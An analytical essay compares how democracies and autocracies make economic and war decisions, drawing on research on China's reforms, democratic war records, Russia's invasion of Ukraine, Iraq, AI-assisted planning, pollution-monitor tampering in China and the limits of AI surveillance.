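Even if a country tried to choose a dictator like Park rather than taking one at random, it would struggle to recognise a good one in time. Chile's economy grew by about 6% per person a year between 1977 and 1981 under Augusto Pinochet, and observers called it a miracle shortly before the country fell into a severe financial crisis. A country that waits twenty years to be sure of its ruler has already taken the risk that he will turn out badly, and it has no peaceful way to replace him if he does.

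### Who made the decisions in China?

Much of the control over China's economy was local, although the country's growth is the best-known argument for central control. The economist Chenggang Xu described the system in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (2011) as "regionally decentralized authoritarianism". The leaders in Beijing appoint, promote and dismiss the senior officials of each province, so those officials can't ignore Beijing. But provincial, city and county governments run most of the economy. They find land for factories, attract investors and often decide how to carry out a reform.

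Xu thinks this produced growth in two ways. Provinces have broadly similar mixes of industries, so Beijing could compare them and promote the officials whose regions grew fastest. Regions could also try out reforms before the whole country adopted them. In 1978 farmers in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui, secretly divided their commune's land among their households. The new leader of Anhui, the province with the terrible death rate in 1960, allowed such experiments to spread. Harvests rose, and by the end of 1983 almost all Chinese farmers worked their own plots. Shenzhen and a few other coastal cities also tested foreign investment.

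This resembles the parallel experiments that defenders of decentralisation recommend, except that the central government could stop any of them. It also resembles the contest that helped to cause the famine, in which officials competed for promotion by reporting false harvests. The later contest worked better partly because factories and exports are harder to fake than grain harvests, and partly because Deng wanted to know what worked. Xu points out that such contests suit a single goal that the central government can measure. Officials promoted for economic growth had little reason to care about polluted rivers or unsafe mines.

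China is therefore good evidence that a country can grow very fast without elections. It's poor evidence that a small group in the capital can run an economy, which Mao had already tried. (Whether AI could supply the local knowledge that planners lack is a separate question.)

### AI as an industry

Economists have long expected autocracies to be bad at advanced technology, because inventors fear that the state will seize what they build and rulers fear that new industries will threaten them. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) argue that facial recognition may be an exception, since it helps rulers stay in power. They combined data on unrest across China, local police purchases of facial-recognition systems, and the software that AI firms registered.

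Police forces bought more facial recognition systems after unrest. To test whether they worked, the economists used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that usually led to protests had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI that other government departments had bought did not reduce the effect.

The firms benefited too. Two years after winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Many were for commercial customers. The firm was also about three times as likely to start exporting, and there was no sign that firms without contracts suffered. Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly small inventions, and they don't claim that Chinese AI grew mainly out of repression.

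Better surveillance may also make the government's other decisions worse. Rulers learn from protests that a policy is failing, as China's did shortly before they abandoned zero-Covid, and police who prevent protests remove that warning. The buyers in this study were local police agencies responding to local trouble, which fits Xu's description better than it fits a single plan from Beijing.

General-purpose AI models allow a broader comparison. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used ratings from people who compared answers from two unnamed chatbots. In these ratings, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February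 2025. Epoch combines results from many tests, including difficult ones, whereas people chatting with a model may not notice a difference that would matter in research. Developers release new models every few months, so either gap can change quickly.

A gap of several months shows that a country under one-party rule can work near the frontier of AI. It doesn't show that government direction of AI research works as well as competition, because China's leading developers are competing firms. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, Alibaba is an online retailer that also sells cloud computing, and Moonshot AI is a start-up. They compete for customers and engineers, and rivals can build on the many models they have released for anyone to download. The leading American developers are also private firms, so the comparison is mostly between two competitive industries under different governments.

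The size of the gap also doesn't show which country's system is better at invention. Catching up is usually easier than leading, since a follower can read the leader's papers and train on its models' answers. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese firms may have achieved more with what they had than the gap suggests.

Chinese firms also compete only as long as the party allows it. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they halted the share sale of Ant Group, his payments company, which would have been the largest in history. Investors had already ordered shares, but no court or opposition party could reverse the decision.

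## Do democracies choose and fight wars better?

A country can't test a war on a small scale first, the way China tested a farm reform in one village in 1978. War also exposes false reports sooner than most policies do, because the enemy has no reason to act as if they were true. Many writers have expected democracies to be bad at war. Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied the United States in the 1830s, thought democratic governments were clearly worse than others at foreign policy.

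By Reiter and Stam's count in *Democracies at War* (2002), democracies had won more than three-quarters of their wars since 1815. The data leave out draws and have 197 entries, each for one country in one war or phase of a war.

| Type of government | Won when it started the war | Won when another country started it |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Mixed | 21 of 36 (58%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
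| Dictatorship | 21 of 35 (60%) | 16 of 47 (34%) |

Reiter and Stam think that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully because they are likely to lose their jobs if they are defeated. Suppose any leader gains 1 point from a victory, while an elected leader loses 4 points from a defeat and a dictator, who can jail his critics, loses only 1. The elected leader should attack only if his chance of winning is above 80%, and the dictator only if his is above 50%. If every chance of winning from 0 to 100% is equally common, the democracy will win 90% of the wars it starts and the dictatorship 75%, even if their armies are equally good. Elected leaders may also estimate their chances better, since journalists can question the plan and officers promoted on merit can speak frankly.

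Reiter and Stam argue that democracies also fight better, because societies that value individuals produce soldiers who show more initiative and officers who lead better. They rejected the idea that democracies win because they are richer or because they come to one another's rescue. Choosing wars carefully can't directly explain the right-hand column of the table, since the democracies there didn't choose to fight. Something else must have helped them, such as better soldiers, safer borders or attackers who misjudged them.

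### Recounting the wars

The political scientist Michael Desch argued that most of these wars provide little evidence about democracy. In *Democracy and Victory* (Desch, 2002), he excluded wars in which one side had more than twice the other's strength on at least two of three measures (steel production, troops and population). He also excluded those that mattered far more to one side, and those that a democracy won mainly through the efforts of an undemocratic ally. Reiter and Stam credit Britain and the United States with defeating Nazi Germany, for example, but about 85% of the German army was on the Soviet front for most of that war. Desch counted only 21 of 75 wars as fair fights, and the more democratic side won 12 of them.

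Desch's count gives little support to the idea that democracies fight better, because a side with no advantage would win at least 12 of 21 fights about a third of the time. But the count doesn't refute the idea either, since a side with a 70% chance in each fight would still win 12 or fewer about 15% of the time. Removing the mismatches also removes some of the best evidence for careful selection, because a leader who attacks only when he is confident of winning will often attack much weaker countries.

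Desch also suspected that being rich, well educated and protected by the sea helps countries both become democratic and win wars. Britain has won 35 of about 43 wars since 1648, though it was not a democracy for most of that time. France, which is easier to invade, won 18 of 31. Britain, Israel and the United States also account for about three-quarters of the victories by the most democratic countries in Reiter and Stam's data, so the result could reflect those countries' circumstances.

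Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies*, objected to leaving out draws, because a leader who starts only wars he expects to win should avoid a stalemate as well as a defeat. When Downes included draws and countries that joined a war already under way, democracies still won somewhat more often, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The result in the table depends on how a couple of wars are counted. If democracies that started wars had the same 59% chance of winning as other countries that started them, they would win at least 14 of 15 about 0.4% of the time. If Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon counts as a draw, as Desch thinks it should, and the American war in Vietnam does too, the democratic record falls to 13 wins in 16. With the same 59% chance, democracies would do at least that well about 6% of the time. This overstates the change, because counting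 the other countries' draws would lower their 59% too.

Vietnam is also hard for the theory to explain. Downes found that President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers expected a long and costly stalemate when they escalated the war in 1965. Johnson feared that withdrawal would cause a political backlash and destroy his programme of social reforms, so his dependence on voters and Congress pushed him towards a bad war. Reiter replied in *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues, 2011) that one case can't refute a theory about probabilities. He also pointed out that Johnson had heard arguments for withdrawal, whereas Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 after his intelligence agencies told him that the Iranian army would surrender.

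Victories are also a flawed measure of decision quality, because a country can win a war that it should never have fought. *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (Reiter, 2010) defends counting a war as won if the army achieved its immediate military goals, which makes it easier to count wars consistently. Reiter argues that people disagree too much about long-term benefits to use them instead, and notes that the Iraq War looked good for American interests in December 2003 and like a disaster by 2005.

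Democracies seem to be no worse at war than autocracies and probably win somewhat more of the wars they start. The size of this advantage is uncertain, and there is better evidence that they choose beatable opponents than that they fight more skilfully.

### Rulers who can lose their jobs

If fear of losing office makes leaders careful, it should also make dictators careful when their colleagues can remove them. Jessica Weeks tested this in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). She sorted autocracies by whether regime insiders could punish the leader, and by whether the leader and these insiders were civilians or soldiers. Personalist leaders such as Saddam Hussein and Joseph Stalin faced no insiders who could punish them. The Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev was what Weeks calls a machine, in which senior party members could dismiss the leader, as they did in 1964.

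Weeks found that personalist regimes were more likely than democracies to start military disputes and to lose wars, but their leaders were more likely to keep power after a defeat. "Machines", which are civilian autocracies whose elites can remove the leader, started disputes and won wars about as often as democracies did. Military juntas started more disputes than either machines or democracies. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), she attributes this to officers being less sceptical of force than civilians are. Another possible reason is that countries with dangerous neighbours may be more likely both to fight and to end up under military rule.

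In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), Alexander Downes praised the book but thought it left out an important kind of regime, civilian governments that couldn't control their armies, such as those of imperial Germany and, at times, imperial Japan. Several people in these regimes could block the leader, but the most powerful of them wanted war. Dividing power therefore makes a government more cautious only if some of the people who share it want caution.

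The same fear of removal affects how armies fight. A ruler who expects a coup may replace able officers with loyal ones, set up rival forces, forbid neighbouring units to communicate and limit realistic training. Political scientists call these measures coup-proofing. They make it harder for officers to overthrow the government, but also to coordinate an attack on a foreign enemy.

Caitlin Talmadge showed in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that autocracies differ greatly in how well they fight. North Vietnam's party leaders were secure enough to train their soldiers for battle and promote them on merit, and their army fought very well. South Vietnam's rulers feared their own generals, and most of their army fought badly. After Iran captured Iraq's Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam Hussein began giving his best units more competent commanders and realistic training. They retook the peninsula in 1988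 in less than two days.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Vladimir Putin could have known that Ukrainians would resist an invasion. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that a polling firm with close ties to the FSB, Russia's security service, had found that 84% of Ukrainians would regard Russian troops as occupiers and only 2% as liberators. The FSB's Ukraine specialists nevertheless told the Kremlin that the government in Kyiv would soon fall. Three weeks before the invasion, the retired colonel Mikhail Khodaryonok ridiculed hopes of a quick victory in an article for a Moscow newspaper. The CIA director had also warned Putin about the consequences.

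Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hardly anyone could object in a way that might have changed Putin's decision. On 21 February he had the members of his Security Council come to a lectern, one after another, to support recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine. When his foreign intelligence chief hesitated, Putin told him on television to speak plainly. Dmitry Kozak, a senior aide, reportedly argued against war and lost. Few people could point out flaws in the plan because Putin kept the invasion secret from many other officials. Some army units learned only hours beforehand that they were going to fight.

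Autocrats were not alone in misjudging how the invasion of Ukraine would go. Putin's loyal advisers seem to have told him what he already believed, but American officials, who had excellent intelligence about Russia's plans, also thought Kyiv might fall within days. They overestimated the Russian army and underestimated the Ukrainians, even though they had no subordinates in Moscow with a motive to flatter them. Putin's error did far more harm because he acted on it.

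The Russian army corrected part of the plan fairly quickly, withdrawing from around Kyiv within six weeks. The government never admitted that the decision had been a mistake. It called the withdrawal a goodwill gesture, and a law passed in March 2022 made spreading "false information" about the army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. That September Putin called up 300,000 reservists. The war was still going on at the end of 2025, and nobody inside Russia had been able to make him end it.

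### The invasion of Iraq

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 mainly because its government claimed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving his nuclear programme. American intelligence agencies had supported these claims in a joint estimate in October 2002. But the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme, and experts at the Energy Department doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. Two weeks before the invasion, the UN's chief nuclear inspector said his teams had found no evidence of a revived programme.

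Many people could object to the Iraq war, and did. In Congress, 156 members voted against authorising it. France and Germany opposed it, and millions of people marched against it. The army's chief of staff told senators that occupying Iraq might take several hundred thousand soldiers, but the deputy defence secretary publicly dismissed his estimate. Nobody went to prison for objecting, but the objections didn't stop the war.

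In Russia, officials seem to have filtered information on its way up to the ruler, while in the United States much of the filtering happened between the government and the public. The published version of the October estimate left out most of the analysts' doubts, and few senators seem to have read the full text. Downes thinks there is a quite persuasive case that the administration manipulated the debate. Reiter replies in Ball and colleagues' exchange that until the remaining records are public, nobody can know whether President George W. Bush believed the claims.

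The United States admitted the factual error ten months after the invasion. David Kay, who had led the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, told a Senate committee in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". A bipartisan Senate report criticised the intelligence agencies that July. But voters re-elected Bush in November, and he did not acknowledge until December 2005 that much of the intelligence had been wrong. He replaced his defence secretary the day after his party lost Congress in November 2006, and announced a new strategy two months later. The last American troops of the occupation left in December 2011.

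Independent investigators and a free press established the truth long before the government changed its policy. By the time it did, the war had killed tens of thousands of Iraqis, who had no vote in American elections. (The Irish were in a similar position in the 1840s.) Two wars can't show how democracies and autocracies differ in general, but they suggest that elections and free speech may be better at uncovering a mistaken war than at preventing one or ending it quickly.

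### Surviving a bad start

Governments of every kind misjudge wars, so strategic resilience matters. This is the ability to keep fighting effectively after defeats, mistakes or the loss of a leader.

Armies are more resilient when officers on the spot can decide how to carry out an order. Small Ukrainian units around Kyiv often acted on their own initiative in 2022, while Russian generals went to the front to sort out problems, and several died there. On D-Day in 1944, German commanders couldn't move important tank reserves without Adolf Hitler's permission, which came only that afternoon. But an autocrat who trusts his officers can delegate too. The German army's long tradition of delegating decisions helped it defeat France, a democracy with a more rigid command system, in 1940.

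Democracies also have some advantage in borrowing. Eighteenth-century Britain relied largely on borrowed money to fight France, which had more than twice as many people. Lenders trusted Parliament to pay them, whereas French kings repeatedly defaulted. A government that can spend £6 million a year on interest can carry a debt of £200 million at 3%, but only £100 million at 6%. Few Britons could vote at the time, so the advantage came from a legislature that the king couldn't overrule, not from democracy in the modern sense.

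Allies can replace lost equipment and money, as dozens of countries did for Ukraine. They can also question a bad plan if their partner tells them about it. Mussolini invaded Greece in 1940 without consulting Hitler, who soon had to rescue him. But Reiter and Stam didn't find that solidarity among democracies explained why democracies won.

Orderly succession lets a country drop a failing war leader without a crisis. Britain replaced Neville Chamberlain with Winston Churchill in May 1940 after a debate in Parliament. The German officers who wanted to remove Hitler in 1944 had to try to kill him, and their bomb failed to do so. A hereditary ruler's death can also reverse a country's war aims. When the Russian empress Elizabeth died in 1762, Russia was close to defeating Frederick the Great of Prussia. Her nephew and successor, Peter III, admired Frederick and made peace with him.

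Central command has the advantages of speed and secrecy. Israel's surprise attack in 1967 would have gone less well if Egypt had learned of the plan to destroy its air force on the ground. Reiter accepts that secrecy creates a dilemma for his theory, because it also prevents the open debate that is supposed to improve decisions. He thinks democracies often manage both by debating in public whether to fight and keeping the details of operations secret. They did so before D-Day, but the United States planned the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in secret, and a public debate might have stopped it.

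Autocracies may also be better at persisting. Public support for a war tends to fall as casualties rise, and Reiter and Stam found that democracies increasingly seek a draw as a war drags on. This helps them abandon hopeless wars but may also lead them to give up winnable ones. North Vietnam's leaders accepted far heavier losses than the Americans did and eventually won.

The Soviet Union in the Second World War is the strongest example in favor of central command. In the second half of 1941 its government moved about 1,500 large factories east, out of reach of the German army. In 1942 it built more than twice as many tanks as Germany with much less steel. A parliament might have spent weeks debating whose factories and food to take.

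Central command had also helped cause the emergency. Stalin had purged more than 30,000 officers in 1937 and 1938, though he later reinstated many of them, and he dismissed repeated warnings of the German attack. Germany captured about three million Soviet soldiers by the end of 1941. Stalin later gave his best generals more freedom, while Hitler increasingly overruled his. Democracies could also mobilise on a huge scale. By 1943 Britain was spending more than half its national income on the war, under a government that Parliament could have dismissed.

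### AI and the decision to fight

Leaders with better communications have long been tempted to run wars from the capital. Lyndon Johnson and his advisers chose bombing targets in Vietnam at Tuesday lunches. AI that summarises reports from thousands of drones and sensors could make this easier, and leaders might then make more of the decisions themselves.

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI would instead make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI makes prediction easier, so the data and judgement that go with it become more valuable. A system might estimate that a strike has a 90% chance of destroying a missile launcher and a 30% chance of killing people next door, but someone still has to decide whether the strike is acceptable. Full automation should work best for routine tasks with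 plentiful data and clear goals, such as predicting when engines will fail. Strategy is much harder to automate because wars are rare, enemies try to deceive, and governments often disagree internally about what they want.

This argument can apply even if AI is good at prediction, though it might weaken if AI systems became good at judgement as well. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect officers at many levels to have to make more judgements, because conditions differ from place to place and an enemy can corrupt the data. But a ruler could still insist on making those judgements himself and accept the delays.

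The political scientist Michael Horowitz has argued that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may find military AI especially attractive. A drone can't join a coup unless someone takes control of it. Coup-proofing makes a ruler trade his army's fighting ability for his own safety, and autonomous weapons might give him both. But he would then depend on the engineers who build and update the weapons. He might also fight wars better without choosing them any better, because he could start wars that his soldiers would have refused to fight.

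Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways existing AI could influence whether a war starts. An automated defence could respond to a cyberattack or a hostile drone before anyone has decided to fight, or a leader could make the final decision but rely on a system's predictions and recommendations. They expect AI to be used directly in such decisions soon, and note that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all agreed in late 2024 to supply models for American defence or national security work. Those agreements show growing military interest, but not that any government has let AI decide whether to go to war.

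Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will hand over important decisions to an AI system because it seems to reason like a person. People already tend to trust what a computer produces, a habit called automation bias, and the appearance of reasoning could make them defer to it even more. Leaders may also treat the system as responsible for the result. This would weaken the mechanism that Reiter and Stam describe, in which elected leaders are careful about starting wars because voters will blame them for a defeat. A leader has less to lose if he can persuade voters that any sensible person would have followed the system's advice.

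AI advice also depends on which model a government uses. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, tested seven language models on a large set of invented foreign-policy crises. Some models recommended escalation much more readily than others. Many also gave more cautious advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain in comparable situations. Newer models have since replaced these seven, but a leader who consults several systems may still be able to choose the answer he wants.

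## Can AI give the centre the knowledge it lacks?

Even if officials never lied, a ruler would struggle to run an economy, because much of the knowledge he needs never gets into a report. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). One person knows that a lorry will drive home half empty tomorrow, and another knows of spare stock that could keep a factory going if its supplies stopped. Millions of people hold such facts, which soon go out of date. Some of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it but have not written it down, and often cannot. For example, a baker who can feel when dough is ready may be unable to explain how.

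Hayek thought that prices let people use one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and canning factories use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has flooded or somebody has found a new use for tin.

He was replying to socialist economists who thought planners could do the same job. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that without private ownership, factories and machines would have no real prices, so planners couldn't tell which use of them was best. Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. If state factories ordered 120 tonnes of tin at the board's price and state mines offered only 100, the board would raise the price until the two amounts matched. In a 1967 essay, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market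 was a computing device from before the electronic age.

### Gathering, computing and revealing

Lange's computer would help only with the calculation. A planner also has to gather the knowledge and give people a reason to reveal it.

The calculation is harder than Lange supposed. In a 2012 essay, the statistician Cosma Shalizi started from an estimate that the Soviet economy had 12 million kinds of goods. He generously assumed that a computer could solve a planning problem of that size in one second, and that the time needed grows as the size of the problem to the power of 3.5. A plan that treats the same good in different places and on different dates as separate items could easily be a thousand times larger, and would take 1,000^3.5 seconds, or about a thousand years. But planners can accept a rough answer, and markets don't find the perfect one either. Computers also keep getting faster,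 so this obstacle will probably keep shrinking.

Faster computers don't stop people from hiding what they know. Suppose a Soviet factory could make 100 tractors a month. If the manager admitted this, the planners would set him a target of 100, and he would lose his bonus whenever a machine broke down. He was better off claiming he could make 80 and then making 82. Even a very powerful computer would have planned for 80 tractors, because that was the figure it was given. In a market, a factory that exaggerates its need for tin has to pay for the extra tin. Sellers lie too, particularly about quality, but their customers can go elsewhere.

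### Where control should sit

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI could make it much easier to gather knowledge and compute with it, and that this undermines Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. They have in mind AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can.

The model describes a firm with a headquarters and two local managers who run cafés, for example. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, each receives their Shapley value, which is the average amount they add to the income across every order in which the three could have joined. People work harder if they will keep more of what their effort produces, so the question is whose ownership encourages the most valuable effort.

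The two managers can't do business with each other unless headquarters takes part. In half of the possible orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what he could produce alone. If he owns his café, his effort is then worth a fraction α of what it would be worth with headquarters' help. If headquarters owns the café, his effort alone is worth nothing. In one order out of six, he joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. His effort is then worth λ times as much if headquarters owns both cafés and can coordinate them. In the remaining orders everyone else is already there, and ownership makes no difference. Central ownership therefore encourages the manager more if λ/6 is larger than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

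λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always works harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better whenever coordination makes a manager's effort valuable enough. If a manager could produce 20% as much alone, making his effort more than 1.6 times as valuable would be enough.

In the model, Hayek's argument becomes the assumption that only a manager can hold his local knowledge and that his café is useless without it. Headquarters therefore gains nothing from owning one café when it is working only with the manager of the other. The benefit of coordination drops out of the comparison, and the managers should own their cafés. If AI can record a manager's knowledge and pass it on, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the café, and the original condition applies again.

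AI also increases how much headquarters can handle. With N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of K, central ownership is better if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 6 if headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, by 2.4 if it can keep track of 50, and by 1.2 if it can keep track of all 100.

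In the model, nobody lies, and headquarters has a manager's knowledge once it can be transferred. But a manager who hands over everything he knows can no longer earn much on his own, so he has a reason to stop the system from learning it. Headquarters in the model could compensate him when they agree on who owns what. A government that can order people to hand over their knowledge has less need to compensate them, and may get worse knowledge as a result.

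### Cookies, supermarkets and one-person companies

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their early evidence comes mostly from ordinary information technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said the manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart linked all its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% today.

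These trends fit the predictions, but mergers, cheaper transport and weak competition policy could also explain much of the concentration. AI that could do a manager's whole job would be a stronger test. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that when Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in 2025, Claude made some very bad decisions and the shop lost money. Better models may well do the job properly.

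Walmart's success is weaker evidence for central planning than it looks. The company plans an enormous supply chain, but it takes the prices of steel, lorries and labour from outside markets, and it loses customers to competitors when it plans badly. A planner in charge of the whole economy would have neither outside prices nor competitors to guide it.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb replies to the two economists that a lot of tacit knowledge is at headquarters. A café chain's head office understands marketing and supply chains, while the local manager mostly follows a manual. If AI can transfer this knowledge, a café owner could get the head office's skills and leave the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it at developing new products. He also expects access to AI to spread quickly, since 40% of American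 adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outwards, but think central control would still prevail wherever decisions depend heavily on one another. They see a billion-dollar company built by one person with AI as a sign of concentration, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralisation. He also questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms. His own example of small sellers on Amazon is ambiguous, since they choose what to sell but Amazon sets the terms. AI's effect on concentration probably depends on whether several developers keep competing to supply it.

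Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists who estimated democracy's effect on growth, raises a different objection in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023, republished by Diplomatic Courier). He argues that Hayek cared about how societies create information as well as how they use it. Nobody could have looked up the demand for smartphones in 1990, because it didn't exist until companies made some and people tried them. AI might predict demand for new products better than planners did, or help them run trials, but a planner who controls all the money could still reject every unusual idea.

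Acemoglu adds that Stalin had enough information during the famine that killed millions of Ukrainians in the early 1930s, and used it to take as much grain as possible. His aims were bad, and more data would not have fixed them. Acemoglu also worries that a large share of people may end up getting their information from the same AI model, in which case markets would be centralising knowledge too.

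### Pollution monitors that report to Beijing

Automated air-pollution monitors in China are the best evidence that technology can stop false reporting. The central government wanted cleaner air and judged local officials partly on whether they achieved it, but those same officials collected the readings and submitted them unchecked. They could leave out the dirtiest days or write down lower numbers. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings, which were typically higher than the official ones, and people started to doubt the government's figures.

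From 2012 the government connected monitoring stations to a network that sent their readings to Beijing as they came in and published them every hour on websites and phone apps. If two neighbouring stations disagreed, the system raised an alert. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) found the exact date on which each of 123 cities connected its stations and compared readings from just before and just after. The study covered 654 stations. It used PM10, particles less than 10 micrometres across, because the cities kept the same PM10 equipment and method. There was no reason for actual pollution to jump on the day a city connected its stations, so a sudden jump in the readings would mean that the old figures were false.

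Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre. The average afterwards was 99.5, so officials had been reporting roughly 65 when the true figure was about 100. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. Separate estimates for 74 cities showed clear under-reporting in 33, and it tended to be worse in poorer cities and those with dirtier air. Cities could connect before their deadline and might have picked a time of year when pollution was falling, so the economists looked separately at cities that waited until the deadline. Greenstone and colleagues describe the increase as lasting in the version they published in 2022.

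People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the change. The government was publicising the dangers of pollution at the same time, so the new readings may explain only part of the increase. Still, the false figures had probably left many people less protected than they wanted to be.

### How officials adapted

The new system stopped officials from editing the numbers, but they could still interfere with the air reaching the sensors. Some sprayed water near them, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government hired six private firms to run the stations.

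Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, argue that many cities then won over the firms running their monitors by giving them other work. The chance that a city had such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%, and the increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a city signed a contract, its stations reported cleaner air but satellites detected no change, and officials penalised fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. By a rough calculation, collusion undid 65–130% of the 2016 reform's improvement in the cities that signed these contracts.

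Lin Yang's discussant slides for the paper, *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"* (2026), raise some good doubts. A city might hire the firm because its staff are already there. The satellite data are too coarse to distinguish fraud from moving a polluter a few kilometres from the station. And a bribe in the form of a contract costs money, whereas altering the readings used to be free, so the reform may have reduced cheating without ending it. Cheating did continue in places. In 2018 the authorities detained 16 people in the city of Linfen, including staff of one of the six firms, for tampering that lowered readings by 30–50%.

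Officials can also improve an accurate reading without improving much else. A water monitor detects only pollution from upstream. According to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, Chinese officials enforced stricter rules on factories just upstream of monitors and neglected those downstream.

Democracies have the same problem. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examined more than 1,300 American air monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where clusters of them seemed to be switched off strategically when pollution was likely to be high. A monitor in Jersey City collected 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert.

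Central control can still bring gains. In 2016 China began moving environmental enforcement from counties to the cities above them. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources* concludes that this can reduce air pollution, probably because it frees inspectors from powerful local interests. The case for central control is strongest when local officials profit from a harm, such as pollution, that machines can measure.

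### Why discontent is harder to measure than dust

Dust in the air is easier to measure than a general's loyalty. PM10, a standard measure of dust, has an agreed definition, and anyone with a satellite or a cheap monitor can check the government's figure. The dust also doesn't change because someone is measuring it. Loyalty has no agreed definition or independent check, and a disloyal general has more reason than anyone else to act loyal. A system that learns how loyal generals behave will therefore also learn how careful plotters behave, and won't be able to tell them apart. The government may not discover the mistake until there is a coup.

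Measuring discontent is somewhat easier, because people reveal it, perhaps unintentionally, when they withdraw their savings, move away or stop having children. AI could combine millions of such signs, and perhaps read private messages too, which could tell a ruler much more than informers did. But people change their behaviour once they learn what the state is watching, and the signs rarely show which policy made them unhappy.

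Judging whether a policy is good is a different problem, because it depends on what would have happened without it. A government can sometimes find out by trying the policy in some towns and not in others. If the policy cleans up a river but closes a factory, the government then has to decide how much each is worth, which no sensor can measure.

Rare threats are also hard to identify accurately. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are plotting against the government, and an AI system flags 99% of plotters and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred suspects is guilty. Suppose the police then raise the threshold for suspicion, so that the system flags only 0.01% of innocent people but misses half of the plotters. One in three of the roughly 1,500 suspects would be guilty, but 500 plotters would go unnoticed.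 *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, calls this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argues that more data won't remove it. A better system would make fewer errors of both kinds, but the police would still have to decide which kind to reduce at the expense of the other, and arresting many innocent people may create new opponents.

### Spirals of delusion

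The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn the old weakness of dictatorships, their wish to concentrate all information in one place, into a decisive advantage. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues nearly the opposite, that AI will learn from data that fear and official ideology have already distorted, and will then present the regime's own assumptions as objective findings.

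Policing shows how this could happen. Suppose two districts have equally many dissidents, but the police believe the northern one has more and send 60 officers there and 40 to the southern one. If each officer makes one arrest, the records show 60 arrests in the north and 40 in the south. An AI system trained on these records will estimate that the north has one and a half times as many dissidents and will recommend the same split of officers. Each year's arrests then seem to confirm the recommendation. Junior officers find it harder to object to the original prejudice because a statistical model now appears to support it.

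Democracies build biased systems too. Amazon trained a recruitment tool on its recruiters' past decisions, and the tool discriminated against women. Farrell and colleagues think democracies are more likely to correct such errors, because the people they harm can protest, sue or go to the newspapers. In an autocracy, the people with the power to fix an error may not see it. Their example is China's campaign against rural poverty. Xi Jinping said the campaign owed much to big data and AI, but he later acknowledged that some officials had met their targets by moving poor villagers into city apartments, where the villagers became poor again.

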